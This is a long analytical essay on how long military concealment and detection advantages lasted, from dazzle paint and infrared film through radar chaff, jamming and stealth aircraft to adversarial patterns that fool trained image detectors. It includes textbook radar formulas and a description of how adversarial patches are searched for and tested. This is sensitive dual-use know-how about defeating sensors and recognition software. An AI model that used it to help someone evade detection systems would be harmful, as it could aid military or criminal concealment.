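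Lovell and colleagues had already found a similar twist when they showed 16 people a computer model of the liner *Mauretania* in five patterns and in plain grey. Meese worked on both studies, so the two aren't fully independent. One U-boat captain recalled mistaking a dazzle ship's stern for its bow until the ship was within half a mile. In the experiment, people seem to have made that mistake in about 3 percent of trials, but no more often with one pattern than another.

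Lovell and colleagues also simulated torpedo attacks. Dazzle helped only if the ship was fast and the submariner was not very prone to the horizon effect. In the freighter example, a commander with a 25-degree horizon effect would already aim about 71 metres too far forward and miss, and the paint would add only about eight metres. For a commander without that bias, the paint alone would cause an error of 26 metres, rising to 49 metres if the ship was moving at 24 knots, which is just enough to miss a destroyer 90 metres long. Experienced sailors in the study were less prone to the horizon effect, so dazzle may have offered some protection against the best commanders. If the ship was heading away, however, the twist caused by the paint would have corrected part of the commander's error.

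The First World War ended eighteen months after the first trial of dazzle paint. The US Navy painted ships in dazzle again in the Second World War, but by then radar could measure a ship's range and course however it was painted. The dazzle patterns that appeared on trucks in Ukraine in 2026 are meant to confuse software.

### Paint against infrared film

Green paint can look the same color as a leaf but reflect a different mixture of light. In *Filters For The Photographic Detection Of Camouflage*, part of an early handbook on aerial photography, Ives explained that foliage reflects some red light that most green pigments do not. With the right filter, a photographer could make the two greens look different.

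Olive-drab paint and leaves differ much more in the near infrared, just beyond the red light that people can see. Chlorophyll, the green substance in leaves, lets infrared through, and the leaf's structure reflects it. The US Army's standard olive-drab paint contained carbon black and other pigments that absorbed infrared. In an infrared photograph, a tank that was almost invisible to the eye stood out black against white trees.

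From 1942, Kodak supplied the Allied forces with a colour film that made camouflage easier to distinguish from living plants. Tarkington and Sorem (1963), in *Color and False-Color Films for Aerial Photography*, explain that one of its three layers responded to infrared and that a yellow filter on the lens blocked blue light. Living plants came out red and most green paints dull blue. Branches cut to cover a gun lost their bright red as they withered.

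Chemists had developed a countermeasure before Kodak supplied the film. In May 1941, two inventors in Cleveland, Ohio, applied for a patent on an olive-drab paint that reflected infrared much as leaves do. *Process of preparing coating materials* (1942) describes replacing pigments that absorbed infrared with others, such as chromium oxide, while keeping the same visible colour. As little as 1 percent carbon black in a yellow pigment ruined the effect. The inventors wrote that black-and-white infrared photography had already greatly reduced the value of camouflage.

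A new paint formula didn't protect vehicles still in the old paint, though, and they remained as easy to find as before. In October 1943, Kodak still claimed in a notice in Home Movies (1943) that infrared film could expose netting, paint and artificial trees, although it had a product to sell. The US Army eventually issued all its camouflage materials with pigments that reflected infrared. By 1963, Kodak had replaced the wartime film with one three times as sensitive to light.

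### Heat and radar

Thermal cameras detect longer-wave infrared, which objects give off themselves. The amount rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature (degrees above absolute zero). An engine deck at 57°C therefore radiates about 68 percent more energy than ground at 17°C, if the surfaces are otherwise alike:

(330 ÷ 290)⁴ ≈ 1.68

A new pigment in the visible colour coat does little to hide a vehicle's heat. A net can insulate the vehicle or carry a coating that radiates less, but the engine's heat still has to escape somewhere. A parked vehicle that has cooled down is much easier to hide than a moving one.

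American tanks began carrying thermal sights in 1979. During the 1991 Gulf War, American F-111 crews used thermal cameras to find Iraqi tanks dug into the desert. The tanks stood out after sunset because their metal cooled more slowly than the sand. But GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an audit for the US Congress, found that many claims of success for laser-guided bombs and other advanced weapons were overstated or impossible to verify.

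Multispectral nets are designed to hide equipment from ordinary cameras, thermal cameras and radar at once. In 2018 the US Army was still ordering a new generation of them, nearly forty years after its tanks received thermal sights. Earlier nets already offered some protection, so thermal cameras did not have one unbroken advantage throughout that period, but they clearly remained useful after the first countermeasures appeared.

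Imaging radar works at night and through cloud. As the aircraft flies, a computer combines echoes from many points along its path into a picture as sharp as a much larger antenna would produce. Aircraft designers responded to radar by reducing their aircraft's echoes, but a ground force can also produce false ones cheaply. Three metal plates that meet at right angles, like the corner of a box, send radar waves straight back. If the edges are a metres long and the wavelength is λ metres, the largest radar cross-section (a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar) is:

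4πa⁴ ÷ 3λ²

At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a corner reflector with 30-centimetre edges has a radar cross-section of about 38 square metres, comparable to that of many military vehicles. But a single reflector shows up as one bright point, so a convincing decoy needs several in the right places. It may also need the right shape to fool ordinary cameras and a heater to fool thermal ones.

### Scud launchers in Iraq, 1991

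Iraq fired nearly 90 Scud ballistic missiles during the Gulf War, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The American-led coalition bombed the fixed launch sites on the first night, but Iraq had already hidden its mobile launchers. Their crews shortened launch preparations, avoided radio signals and set out decoys. United Nations observers later found that beyond about 25 yards, they couldn't tell the best decoys from real launchers by eye.

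Coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The *weapons* page of the American documentary series Frontline quotes the Gulf War Air Power Survey's conclusion that most, and perhaps all, of these targets were decoys, tanker trucks or other things that resembled launchers. Iraq probably had no more than thirty-odd mobile launchers, and at least 19 survived. At a press conference on 30 January, American officers showed a video of an attack on what they said were at least three launchers but were probably fuel trucks.

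Crews on patrol saw 42 Scud launches but found a target and released weapons after only eight of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports that a launcher could be five miles away within ten minutes, leaving 78 square miles to search. The search area grows with the square of the delay, so after twenty minutes it would be about 314 square miles.

The hunt may still have slowed Iraq's launches, since moving and hiding take time. Iraq fired 4.7 missiles a day in the first week and an average of 1.5 a day after that, although the rate rose again towards the end. But Iraq may also have been saving missiles, so the hunt may not explain the whole decline.

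### Tanks in Kosovo, 1999

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its violence against Kosovo's Albanian population. Yugoslav troops scattered and hid in woods and villages. *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, an article in The Independent, cites a Yugoslav military official who said that batteries fired and then left mock-ups in their place. By the time NATO had identified a battery's position and sent an aircraft back, the aircraft was bombing a mock-up.

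The estimates of what NATO hit differ enormously. Nardulli, Perry and colleagues (2002), in *Disjointed War*, a RAND study for the US Army, compare three sets:

| | First claim, June 1999 | NATO's revision, September 1999 | Newsweek, May 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | 450 | 389 | 20 |

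The figures differ partly because they count different things. In their June briefing, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff didn't specify whether the vehicles were damaged or destroyed, although the defence secretary spoke of destroying them. In September NATO counted strikes that at least two sources supported, such as a pilot's report and a cockpit video. Newsweek counted wreckage that investigators had found on the ground.

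NATO's investigators found 26 wrecks in the tank category. A British minister told Parliament that these were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns (Hansard, 2000), so Newsweek's figure of 14 doesn't contradict NATO's 26. The dispute is about the other 67 vehicles in NATO's revised count.

NATO's explanation was that the Yugoslavs had quickly removed damaged equipment, but a team that visited almost all the reported sites saw no drag marks. Nardulli and colleagues also doubt that Yugoslavia would have risked its few heavy transporters under air attack to recover scrap. Some vehicles may have survived a near miss or needed only minor repairs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* defends the official count, arguing that Newsweek had seen only a working draft from one part of the investigation, which was meant to study the effects of particular weapons.

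Under an arms-control agreement, Yugoslavia declared 1,025 tanks before the war and 1,016 afterwards. The drop of nine suggests modest losses, but it can't be a simple count of the tanks NATO destroyed, because investigators found 14 wrecked. Some of the wrecks may have had little military value, since Time's *Milosevic's Famous Cardboard Tank Trick* reported that the bombed equipment included obsolete tanks. The true number of tanks and self-propelled guns destroyed is probably much closer to 26 than to 93.

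Decoys were only one reason for this. Cloud covered at least half the sky 72 percent of the time, and pilots usually stayed at medium altitude to avoid missiles and guns. They also had to positively identify each target before attacking, to avoid killing the people they were meant to protect.

NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, argued that the bombing had at least kept Yugoslavia's heavy weapons in hiding. This hampered Yugoslav forces, but less than it would have in a war against a strong army, because they didn't need tanks to drive unarmed people from their homes. A NATO pilot recalled in NDU Press (2019) that these forces travelled from village to village in civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules forbade pilots to attack.

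### What made an advantage last

A sensor that works in a new part of the spectrum may help the finder for longer than a sharper version of an old one. The hider can respond to a sharper camera by improving the same disguise, but a new kind of sensor may require new materials on every vehicle. Thermal cameras fit this pattern, and so does the Allies' 10-centimetre radar, which German submarines could not detect for more than a year.

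Infrared film fits this pattern less well, because chemists had a suitable paint before the film entered service. A tank doesn't need to absorb near-infrared light, so changing the pigment was enough to counter the film. Thermal sensors are harder to counter because they detect heat from the engine, which a tank can't do without. How long a sensor keeps its advantage may therefore depend more on whether the target can do without the feature it detects than on whether the sensor uses a new part of the spectrum.

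During the Scud hunt, coalition aircraft already had thermal cameras and radar, but their crews couldn't tell a launcher from a truck. A sharper picture might have helped them more than another kind of sensor.

These cases are a skewed sample. Much of the evidence from Iraq and Kosovo exists because investigators could visit the sites afterwards and because officials had made claims worth disputing. A net that hid a gun for three years probably left no record, since the pilots who flew over it never knew the gun was there. Averaging the famous cases therefore can't tell historians how long an advantage typically lasted.

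The idea that decoys stay useful because checking takes time has better support. Suppose a crew has an hour to search an area with ten launchers, and needs six minutes to inspect each object. Without decoys, it can inspect all ten launchers. If the defender adds 40 decoys that the crew can tell from launchers only up close, the crew can still inspect ten objects, but on average only two of them will be launchers.

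In Kosovo, the delay between spotting a gun and returning to bomb it gave the Yugoslavs time to swap it for a mock-up. In Iraq, crews often attacked without being able to check their targets, so the coalition wasted strikes. It also believed for a while that it had destroyed launchers that were still firing. Some of the most effective decoys there were ordinary tanker trucks, which cost the Iraqi army nothing.

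If the crew in the example could inspect an object in one minute, it could check all 50 within the hour and find every launcher. The defender would then need 290 decoys, instead of 40, to limit the crew to finding two launchers. Recognition software can examine a picture in seconds, but an aircraft still has to fly close enough to take a picture that shows the difference between a launcher and a decoy.

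## How long jamming and stealth worked against radar

A radar sends out a pulse of radio waves and times the echo. The waves travel at the speed of light, so an echo that returns after a thousandth of a second comes from something 150 kilometres away. In the Second World War, radar found bombers in the dark and submarines far out at sea, so their crews had good reason to jam it, or at least to detect when it was pointed at them.

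### The fourth-root rule

USAFA's *The Radar Range Equation*, a lesson from the US Air Force Academy, derives the basic formula in steps. The transmitted power spreads over an ever larger sphere, so it weakens with the square of the distance R. The target reflects an amount that depends on its radar cross-section, σ. The echo then spreads in the same way on its return, and the antenna catches a small part of it:

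received power = (P × G₁ × G₂ × λ² × σ) ÷ ((4π)³ × R⁴)

P is the transmitted power and λ is the wavelength. G₁ and G₂ measure how tightly the antenna concentrates its beam when sending and receiving. If S is the weakest echo that the radar can distinguish from noise, then:

maximum range = [(P × G₁ × G₂ × λ² × σ) ÷ ((4π)³ × S)]^(1/4)

A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of both its transmitted power and the target's cross-section, so even a large change in cross-section has a modest effect on range. In the lesson's example, a one-megawatt radar detects a target of one square metre at 472 kilometres. If the target's cross-section is cut to a thousandth of that, the range falls to 84 kilometres. If it is cut to a ten-thousandth, the range falls to 47 kilometres, and the radar would have to transmit 10 gigawatts to restore the original range through power alone.

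At 900 kilometres an hour, an aircraft covers 472 kilometres in about half an hour but 47 kilometres in about three minutes. At the shorter range, a row of these radars 100 kilometres apart would also leave gaps in coverage of nearly six kilometres. USAFA's *Kill Chain & the EW Framework* explains that stealth reduces the area each radar can defend but doesn't make an aircraft invisible.

Designers reduce an aircraft's cross-section mainly by shaping it to reflect waves away from the radar. This works best when the surfaces are many wavelengths across, because they then act like mirrors. The reflected beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the panel's length. A three-metre panel reflects 3-centimetre waves in a beam about half a degree wide, which will usually miss the radar, but the same panel scatters 2-metre waves across nearly 40 degrees. Fins and edges about a metre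 long can also resonate at that wavelength, as an antenna does, and produce a strong echo whatever their angle.

Absorbent coatings have a similar limit. The simplest kind has to be about a quarter of a wavelength thick, which is less than a centimetre for 3-centimetre waves but half a metre for 2-metre waves.

### Metal strips over Hamburg

A bomber crew can also hide its echo among false ones. A strip of foil half a wavelength long reflects radar strongly for its size. Germany's Würzburg radars, which directed guns and night fighters, used a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so the British needed strips about 27 centimetres long. A well-spread cloud of N strips has an average cross-section of roughly:

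0.15 × N × λ²

For 2,000 strips this comes to about 84 square metres, comparable to a heavy bomber. Crews threw out a bundle about once a minute.

The British code-named the strips Window. They could have used them in 1942 but waited more than a year, fearing that the Germans would copy the idea and blind British radar. German engineers had already discovered the same effect, but their superiors kept it secret for fear that the British would copy it. That secrecy also limited German work on a defence.

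Bomber Command first dropped foil strips to jam German radar in its raid on Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. It had lost 4.7 percent of the aircraft it sent to the Ruhr that spring and early summer.

| Night | Target | Aircraft sent | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–25 July 1943 | Hamburg | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 27–28 July 1943 | Hamburg | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| 29–30 July 1943 | Hamburg | 777 | 28 | 3.6% |
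| 2–3 August 1943 | Hamburg | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |
| 17–18 August 1943 | Peenemünde | 596 | 40 | 6.7% |
| 19–20 February 1944 | Leipzig | 823 | 78 | 9.5% |
| 30–31 March 1944 | Nuremberg | 795 | 95 | 11.9% |

The Germans first responded by changing tactics. Single-seat fighters flew over the burning city and looked for bombers against the fires and searchlights. Controllers stopped guiding each fighter to a single bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on where the bomber stream was heading. By early 1944, many night fighters also carried a new radar, the SN-2. Its wavelength was more than three metres, so the short strips barely affected it.

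The table overstates the recovery because it includes some of Bomber Command's worst nights of the war. A thunderstorm contributed to the losses on the last Hamburg raid, and moonlight helped the fighters at Peenemünde and Nuremberg. In that winter's raids on Berlin, the British lost 5.8 percent of the aircraft they sent. That was only slightly higher than the loss rate over the Ruhr, and the flights to Berlin were longer.

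The strips gave the bombers about a month of clearly lower losses, but they continued to confuse the radars that aimed German guns after that. In July 1944 a German crew landed by mistake at a British airfield in a night fighter carrying an SN-2 radar, and the British soon had longer strips to use against it.

German bombers dropped strips of their own over Britain, but by then Germany had few bombers left. The British had kept their strips secret for far longer than the Germans took to recover from their use.

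### Submarines that could hear radar

*Battle of the Atlantic*, an American intelligence history, describes airborne radar as the German submarines' chief enemy in direct combat for most of the war. But a submarine can also detect the radar's signal, which travels only one way to reach it, while the echo has to travel back to the aircraft as well. If the distance doubles, the signal reaching the submarine falls to a quarter of its strength, but the echo reaching the aircraft falls to a sixteenth. In principle, a submarine with a good receiver should detect the aircraft first and have time to dive.

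Before the Germans had such a receiver, British airmen already suspected that this was happening. In September 1941, aircraft off Brest switched off their radars in alternate weeks. *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, an American naval analysis written after the war, reports that they made eight contacts in 541 hours with radar and three in 528 hours without it. A difference that large in radar's favour would occur by chance about one time in nine, so the trial didn't prove that radar helped, but it gave the British no reason to switch it off.

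In the summer of 1942, aircraft with radar and searchlights began attacking submarines at night. The first German receiver, Metox, came into use afterwards, and aircraft then sighted a much smaller share of the submarines crossing the Bay of Biscay. According to the naval analysis, warnings from Metox probably do not explain the whole drop. The searchlights may have frightened crews into surfacing by day, which was more dangerous, and the receiver may have given them the confidence to surface at night again.

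Results from Trinidad also cast doubt on how well Metox worked. Between August 1942 and January 1943, aircraft using radar there effectively searched 241 square miles an hour, compared with 127 for aircraft without it. All of that advantage came from September to November. In December and January the two groups did about equally well, but they made only 14 contacts in total, too few to show whether the receivers caused the change.

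The 10-centimetre radar that Metox couldn't detect helped the Allies sink more than 40 submarines in May 1943, although small aircraft carriers also contributed. Submarine losses fell at the end of the summer, mainly because the submarines stayed under water as much as possible. This protected them but also meant they could do little harm to shipping.

The first receiver for the new wavelength, Naxos, was a crude portable unit on a stick that a crewman carried up through the conning tower. Based on earlier months, Allied aircraft flying at night over the Bay of Biscay should have made 149 contacts between October 1943 and January 1944. They sighted 46 submarines, and another 65 probable submarines disappeared from their radar screens before the crews could see them. Even if Naxos caused the entire shortfall, the aircraft still made 31 percent of the expected sightings in the area where the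 receiver should have helped most.

An Allied device called Vixen lowered the radar's power as the aircraft approached, exploiting the difference between the one-way signal and the two-way echo. If the power falls with the cube of the distance, halving the distance cuts the power to an eighth, so the signal at the submarine halves while the echo at the aircraft doubles. The submarine's crew would think the aircraft was leaving. But factories made Vixen slowly and ground crews installed it even more slowly, so its effectiveness was never proven.

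The Germans reacted much faster to the next radar, which used a 3-centimetre wavelength, than they had to the captured 10-centimetre set. They recovered one of the new radars from an aircraft lost over Berlin in January 1944 and began work on a receiver before the Allies had found many submarines with the radar. They started installing the receiver in late spring.

By then, the submarines were relying on the schnorchel, a tube that let them run their diesel engines underwater. Its small head cut the average detection range to about a third. By the fourth-root rule, that corresponds to an echo 81 times weaker, though echoes from waves also made the tube harder to find.

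### The acoustic torpedo

Germany's acoustic torpedo gave it an advantage for a much shorter time. Submarines first used it on a large scale on 20 September 1943, against two convoys crossing the Atlantic close together. Over the next few days they sank three escorts and six merchant ships, damaged another escort beyond repair, and lost three submarines. By the end of the month, American escorts on the Atlantic route had noise-makers to tow behind them. The Allies could respond so quickly because they had done most of the work on a countermeasure before the attack.

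The German navy thought it had sunk about a dozen escorts. Crews dived as soon as they fired, to avoid becoming the torpedo's target, and then counted the explosions they heard. Some of these were depth charges or torpedoes that had hit nothing. Such mistakes can slow adaptation, because a navy that believes its weapon is working has less reason to improve it. German engineers developed a torpedo to overcome the noise-makers, but the war ended before submarines could use it in combat.

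The original torpedo still caused the Allies some trouble, because the noise-maker was so loud that it interfered with the escort's sonar. A captain who towed one was safer from torpedoes but less able to find the submarine.

### Missiles and jammers

North Vietnam first shot down an American aircraft with an SA-2 missile in July 1965. A ground radar tracked both the aircraft and the missile, and operators steered the missile by radio. By American counts, North Vietnam fired about 18 missiles for each aircraft it shot down in 1965, about 35 in 1966 and nearly 60 in 1967.

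American pilots learned to dodge the missile with a hard diving turn. Specialised aircraft attacked the radars with missiles that homed on their signals, so radar crews transmitted for shorter periods. From late 1966, more and more fighters carried jamming pods, which masked their radar echoes with radio noise.

The noise makes only one trip, so at long range it is far stronger than the echo. As the aircraft approaches, the echo grows faster, and at some point the radar can pick it out. Engineers call this distance the burn-through range:

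burn-through range = k × √(σ ÷ J)

J is the jammer's power, and k depends on the radar. If a jammer hides an aircraft until it is 20 kilometres from the radar, doubling the jammer's power reduces that distance only to about 14 kilometres. Pilots got better protection by flying in formation, so that the noise from several jamming pods overlapped and the radar crew couldn't tell the aircraft apart.

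In December 1972, the American B-52 bombers attacking targets around Hanoi carried powerful jammers but flew predictable routes. On the third night, North Vietnam shot down six of the 99 that took part. After a pause for Christmas, 120 bombers attacked from several directions within about 15 minutes, and the Americans lost two. They had changed the plan in less than a week, while the aircraft and missiles stayed the same.

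The number of missiles fired per aircraft lost is a crude measure of jamming, partly because counts of missiles fired can differ so much. American estimates for the December raids exceed 1,000 missiles, while Vietnamese accounts give fewer than 350. For the 15 B-52s lost in the campaign, the ratio could be from about 20 to 80. It also rises when frightened missile crews fire without aiming properly, even if the jamming has no effect.

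In October 1973, Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with the Soviet SA-6 missile. Its guidance signals used frequencies that Israel's American-made jammers didn't cover, and its launchers could move. Israel lost about 100 aircraft in less than three weeks, roughly a quarter of its combat force, to missiles, guns and fighters together. There is no reliable loss ratio for the SA-6 alone, because pilots who flew low to avoid the missiles came within reach of the guns. Israel's first effective response in Egypt was a ground attack. Its troops crossed the Suez Canal on the night of 15 October and began destroying the missile sites that had kept its aircraft away.

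Israel overcame Syria's missile batteries almost nine years later, in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. On 9 June 1982, it used drones to provoke Syrian crews into switching on their radars, then jammed the radars and attacked them with missiles and bombs. It destroyed 17 of 19 batteries in about two hours without losing an aircraft, so the number of Syrian missiles fired per aircraft shot down can't be calculated. Syria had made the attack easier by leaving many batteries in the same positions long enough for Israel to map them.

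### The F-117 and Serbia

The American F-117 entered service in 1983 and first flew in combat over Panama in December 1989. In the 1991 Gulf War it flew nearly 1,300 missions without a loss. Nobody shot one down until 27 March 1999, more than 15 years after it entered service and nine years after its first combat mission.

The Serbian unit that shot down the F-117 used a Soviet P-18 radar, a type introduced in 1970, before the F-117 existed. Stealth shaping works poorly against its wavelength of about two metres. According to the crew, the P-18 picked up the aircraft at roughly 25 kilometres. They then switched on their missile-guidance radar for a few seconds at a time, to avoid attracting an anti-radar missile, and locked on at about 13 kilometres. The second of their two missiles brought the aircraft down.

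That distance roughly matches the radar equation. If a radar can track an ordinary fighter at 75 kilometres, it can track one with a thousandth of the cross-section at about 13 kilometres. The battery could therefore track the aircraft only if it passed close by, and American planning made this more likely. By most accounts, F-117s had used similar routes on earlier nights, and the aircraft that normally jammed or attacked radars were not giving close support.

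Serbia shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft on the fourth night of NATO's 1999 air campaign. Its forces fired several hundred missiles during the campaign, but the only other piloted aircraft they shot down was an F-16. They damaged a second F-117, but the type kept flying missions until the war ended. The US Air Force retired the F-117 from combat in 2008.

### Finding an aircraft and hitting it

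The P-18 could show the Serbian crew where to look, but it couldn't guide their missile. The width of a radar beam in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With 2-metre waves and a 10-metre antenna, the beam is about 10 kilometres wide at a distance of 50 kilometres. Operators can locate a target to perhaps a tenth of the beam's width, but that still leaves an error of a kilometre, and a missile has to pass within tens of metres of its target.

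With 3-centimetre waves, a two-metre antenna would reduce the error to about 75 metres, and the error would shrink further as the target came closer. But a stealthy shape reflects these short waves away from the radar. The defender can therefore detect the aircraft with the longer-wave radar and still be unable to track it accurately enough with the shorter-wave one to hit it.

Russia and China have since built long-wave radars with large arrays of small antennas, which give more accurate positions. Such a radar might guide a missile close enough to a stealth aircraft for the sensor in the missile's nose to take over. But that sensor is small, and if it uses short radar waves, the aircraft's stealthy shape works against it too.

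Another method, passive radar, uses the echoes of existing signals, such as radio and television broadcasts. It transmits nothing, so the aircraft's crew has no radar signal to warn them. A receiver far from the transmitter may also catch waves that the aircraft's shape deflects. *Radar versus Stealth* (2009), a US National Defense University paper, linked this method to the future of American military power. But passive radar depends on suitable transmitters, and the broadcasts it uses have long wavelengths, which again make precise guidance difficult.

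Pilots can also combine stealth with jamming. Cutting an aircraft's cross-section by a factor of 100 reduces a radar's normal range by a factor of only about three, but it reduces the burn-through range by a factor of ten. A modest jammer therefore protects a stealthy aircraft much better than it protects an ordinary one.

### Stealth aircraft over Iran

In June 2025, American B-2 stealth bombers flew from the United States to attack Iran's nuclear sites, and all of them returned. Amiri and Kinnard (2025) reported in *How the US bombarded Iranian nuclear sites while avoiding detection* that the bombers, supported by fighters and tankers, dropped 420,000 pounds of explosives.

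This was a weak test of stealth, because Israel had been attacking Iran's air defences for more than a week. In the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2025), Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute said that Israel could send fighters and even medium-altitude drones into Iranian airspace every day. Those drones had little or no stealth, so if Iran couldn't stop them, it may not have been able to stop a bomber without stealth either.

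The longer campaign that began on 28 February 2026 produced many more losses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft reported lost or damaged by early October. At least 45 were MQ-9 Reapers, slow drones with long, straight wings. The only stealth aircraft on the list is an F-35A fighter that Iranian ground fire damaged on or shortly before 19 March.

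The list omits how many missions each type flew, so we can't calculate loss rates to confirm stealth's apparently excellent record. Many of the other aircraft were on the ground when Iran hit them, and Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es by mistake. That leaves too few cases for a comparison among American crewed combat jets flying against Iran: one F-15E destroyed over the country, one A-10 that crashed after enemy fire hit it, and the damaged F-35A.

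The F-35A's pilot landed safely. Iran's Revolutionary Guard released what seemed to be infrared footage of the hit. TWZ's *USAF F-35 Makes Emergency Landing After Allegedly Being Hit by Iranian Fire* could not verify it, but noted that it resembled footage from passive sensors that the Houthis use in Yemen. In *First F-35 Hit by Iran Due to Passive Detection*, Pandey, a retired Indian air force officer, treats infrared tracking as established and the hit as proof that such sensors can detect stealth aircraft. There is little doubt that they can, since engines give off heat, but it is less certain that one guided this attack.

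Neither radar jamming nor a small radar signature hides an aircraft from an infrared sensor. But an infrared sensor usually has a shorter range than a large radar, and cloud can block its view. TWZ points out that the F-35 has sensors to warn of an approaching missile, which older American fighters lack. An American official told the outlet that an F-35 had to dodge Houthi missiles in 2025.

### Weeks or decades

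The table gives approximate windows for the main cases. Each starts with the measure's first significant use in combat.

| Measure | Answer | Length of window | Value left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil strips, July 1943 | New fighter tactics within weeks, longer-wave radar by early 1944 | About a month against fighters | Strips still misled gun radars |
| Radar and searchlights against submarines, June 1942 | Metox receiver after the summer | A few months | Radar still helped near Trinidad that autumn |
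| 10-centimetre radar, early 1943 | Effective receivers in April 1944 | More than a year | Submarines still had to stay under water |
| Acoustic torpedo, September 1943 | Towed noise-makers | About two weeks | Noise-makers interfered with escorts' sonar |
| SA-2 missile, July 1965 | Jamming pods from late 1966, along with new tactics | About a year and a half | Raids still needed jammers and escorts |
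| SA-6 missile, October 1973 | Ground attack that month, air attack in 1982 | Ten days or almost nine years | Israel still had to plan a major operation to destroy it |
| Stealth aircraft, December 1989 | No reliable answer in wide use | Almost 37 years so far | The window is still open |

The complexity of the weapon doesn't explain these differences. The acoustic torpedo was among the most advanced weapons of its day, but the Allies defeated it with a noisemaker towed on a cable. The torpedo relied only on the sound of a propeller, which was easy to imitate. Foil strips were simple, yet they worked for longer against fighters than the torpedo did against prepared escorts.

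A cheap counter that works on its own can end an advantage quickly, especially if the other side has prepared it in advance. Stealth has lasted partly because no single device is enough to defeat it. Long-wave radars could detect the F-117 from the start, but the defender also needed accurate tracking and a missile close enough to use that tracking. As Luttwak's theory predicts, stealth's success provoked a search for counters, but the theory doesn't cover how long the search will take.

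Stealth has also had an easier test. Stealth aircraft have been used in combat against countries including Panama, Iraq, Serbia and Iran, but never against Russia or China. They also spent most of those 37 years out of combat, which gave defenders few chances to study them. Bomber Command flew 3,095 sorties in four raids on Hamburg, more than twice as many as the F-117 flew in the whole Gulf War. German crews could try out a new tactic within days, while Iraqi crews had only six weeks in 1991 to learn how to find the F-117.

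## Why trained detectors can be fooled, and how well it works in tests

Jammers and stealthy shapes keep a clear signal from reaching the enemy's sensor. A weapon with a target recogniser can fail even when its camera takes a perfect picture, because its software can misidentify what the picture shows. The software becomes unreliable on pictures unlike its training examples, and such pictures often arise by accident. An enemy can also search for a pattern that makes the software misclassify pictures it would otherwise get right.

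### Unfamiliar pictures

Engineers call a picture out of distribution if it is unlike the examples a network learned from. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme case. It involves a widely used detector, a program that finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each. Trained on everyday photographs, the detector scored 0.00 out of 1 on pictures of cars taken from above. After extra training on overhead pictures, the same type of detector scored 0.45.

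A network in this position may still report high confidence. Many networks give each possible label a score and then convert the scores:

confidence in a label = e^(score of that label) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

If the labels are launcher, truck and background, and a picture gets scores of 4, 1 and 1, the confidence in "launcher" is 91 percent. The formula only compares the scores with each other, so it can give 91 percent for a picture that resembles nothing in the training set.

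Defense One reported in December 2021 that an experimental US Air Force tool had learned to find a missile in pictures taken at a slant. When the Air Force gave it near-vertical pictures from another sensor, it was right about 25 percent of the time, but its stated confidence was about 90 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data.

Weather can have the same effect. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time. The software of Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for analysing drone and satellite pictures, was right about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Those models are now old, and public accuracy figures for military recognisers are still rare. The Ukrainian defence ministry's figure of 70 percent comes from different footage,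 so we can't use it to judge whether the technology has improved since.

More varied training images usually help a detector cope with snow and odd angles, but they help less against an enemy who looks for its remaining errors.

### Patterns found by search

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make a network mislabel a picture with high confidence. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe a network that identified a robin with 98 percent confidence but chose the wrong label after they changed each pixel by less than 2 percent of its range.

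Trained detectors can be fooled partly because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a picture is made of 150,000 numbers, and changing any one of them by 0.01 raises or lowers the lead of "launcher" over the other labels by 0.00002. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move the lead by about 0.008. If every change is chosen to lower the lead, it falls by 3, enough to erase the launcher's entire lead in the earlier example. Real networks are more complicated, but they too can be almost immune to random noise and very sensitive to chosen changes.

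To find such changes, a designer turns the training procedure round, keeping the network fixed and adjusting the picture instead.

An army can't edit the enemy's video, but it can change what the camera films. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues at Google printed a bright patch that could make a network mislabel a scene when someone placed it in view. This was an early adversarial pattern of the kind that matters for vehicles, and it didn't need to be faint. The aim of the search is simple to state:

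best pattern = the pattern with the lowest average confidence in "vehicle", taken over many angles, distances and kinds of light

The averaging matters because the side hiding the vehicle can't choose where the drone will be. Suppose a detector reports a vehicle whenever its confidence is above 0.5, and its confidence is normally 0.9. Pattern A lowers this to 0.05 at one distance and has no effect at nine others. Pattern B lowers it to 0.4 at all ten. A search that tested patterns only at the distance where A works would select A, which hides the vehicle at only one of the ten distances. A search that averaged confidence over all ten would select B, because its average is 0.4 and A's is 0.815, and B hides the vehicle at every distance.

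Averaging also makes a pattern much harder to design. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested both approaches on 24 simulated aerial pictures. Designing a separate printable pattern for each picture made the software miss the vehicle every time, while a single pattern meant for all vehicles and views worked on ten of the 24.

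### From the screen to the roof of a car

Researchers at the Dutch institute TNO and the Dutch defence ministry were among the first to try this on military targets seen from above. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) digitally added patterns to satellite pictures of aircraft, but never printed them, and ran a detector called YOLOv2 on the results. They measured average precision, which falls when software misses objects or reports false ones. A pattern on the aircraft covering about 1 percent of the box around each one cut average precision to 38 percent, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 94 percent. A larger pattern beside the aircraft cut it only to 83 percent.

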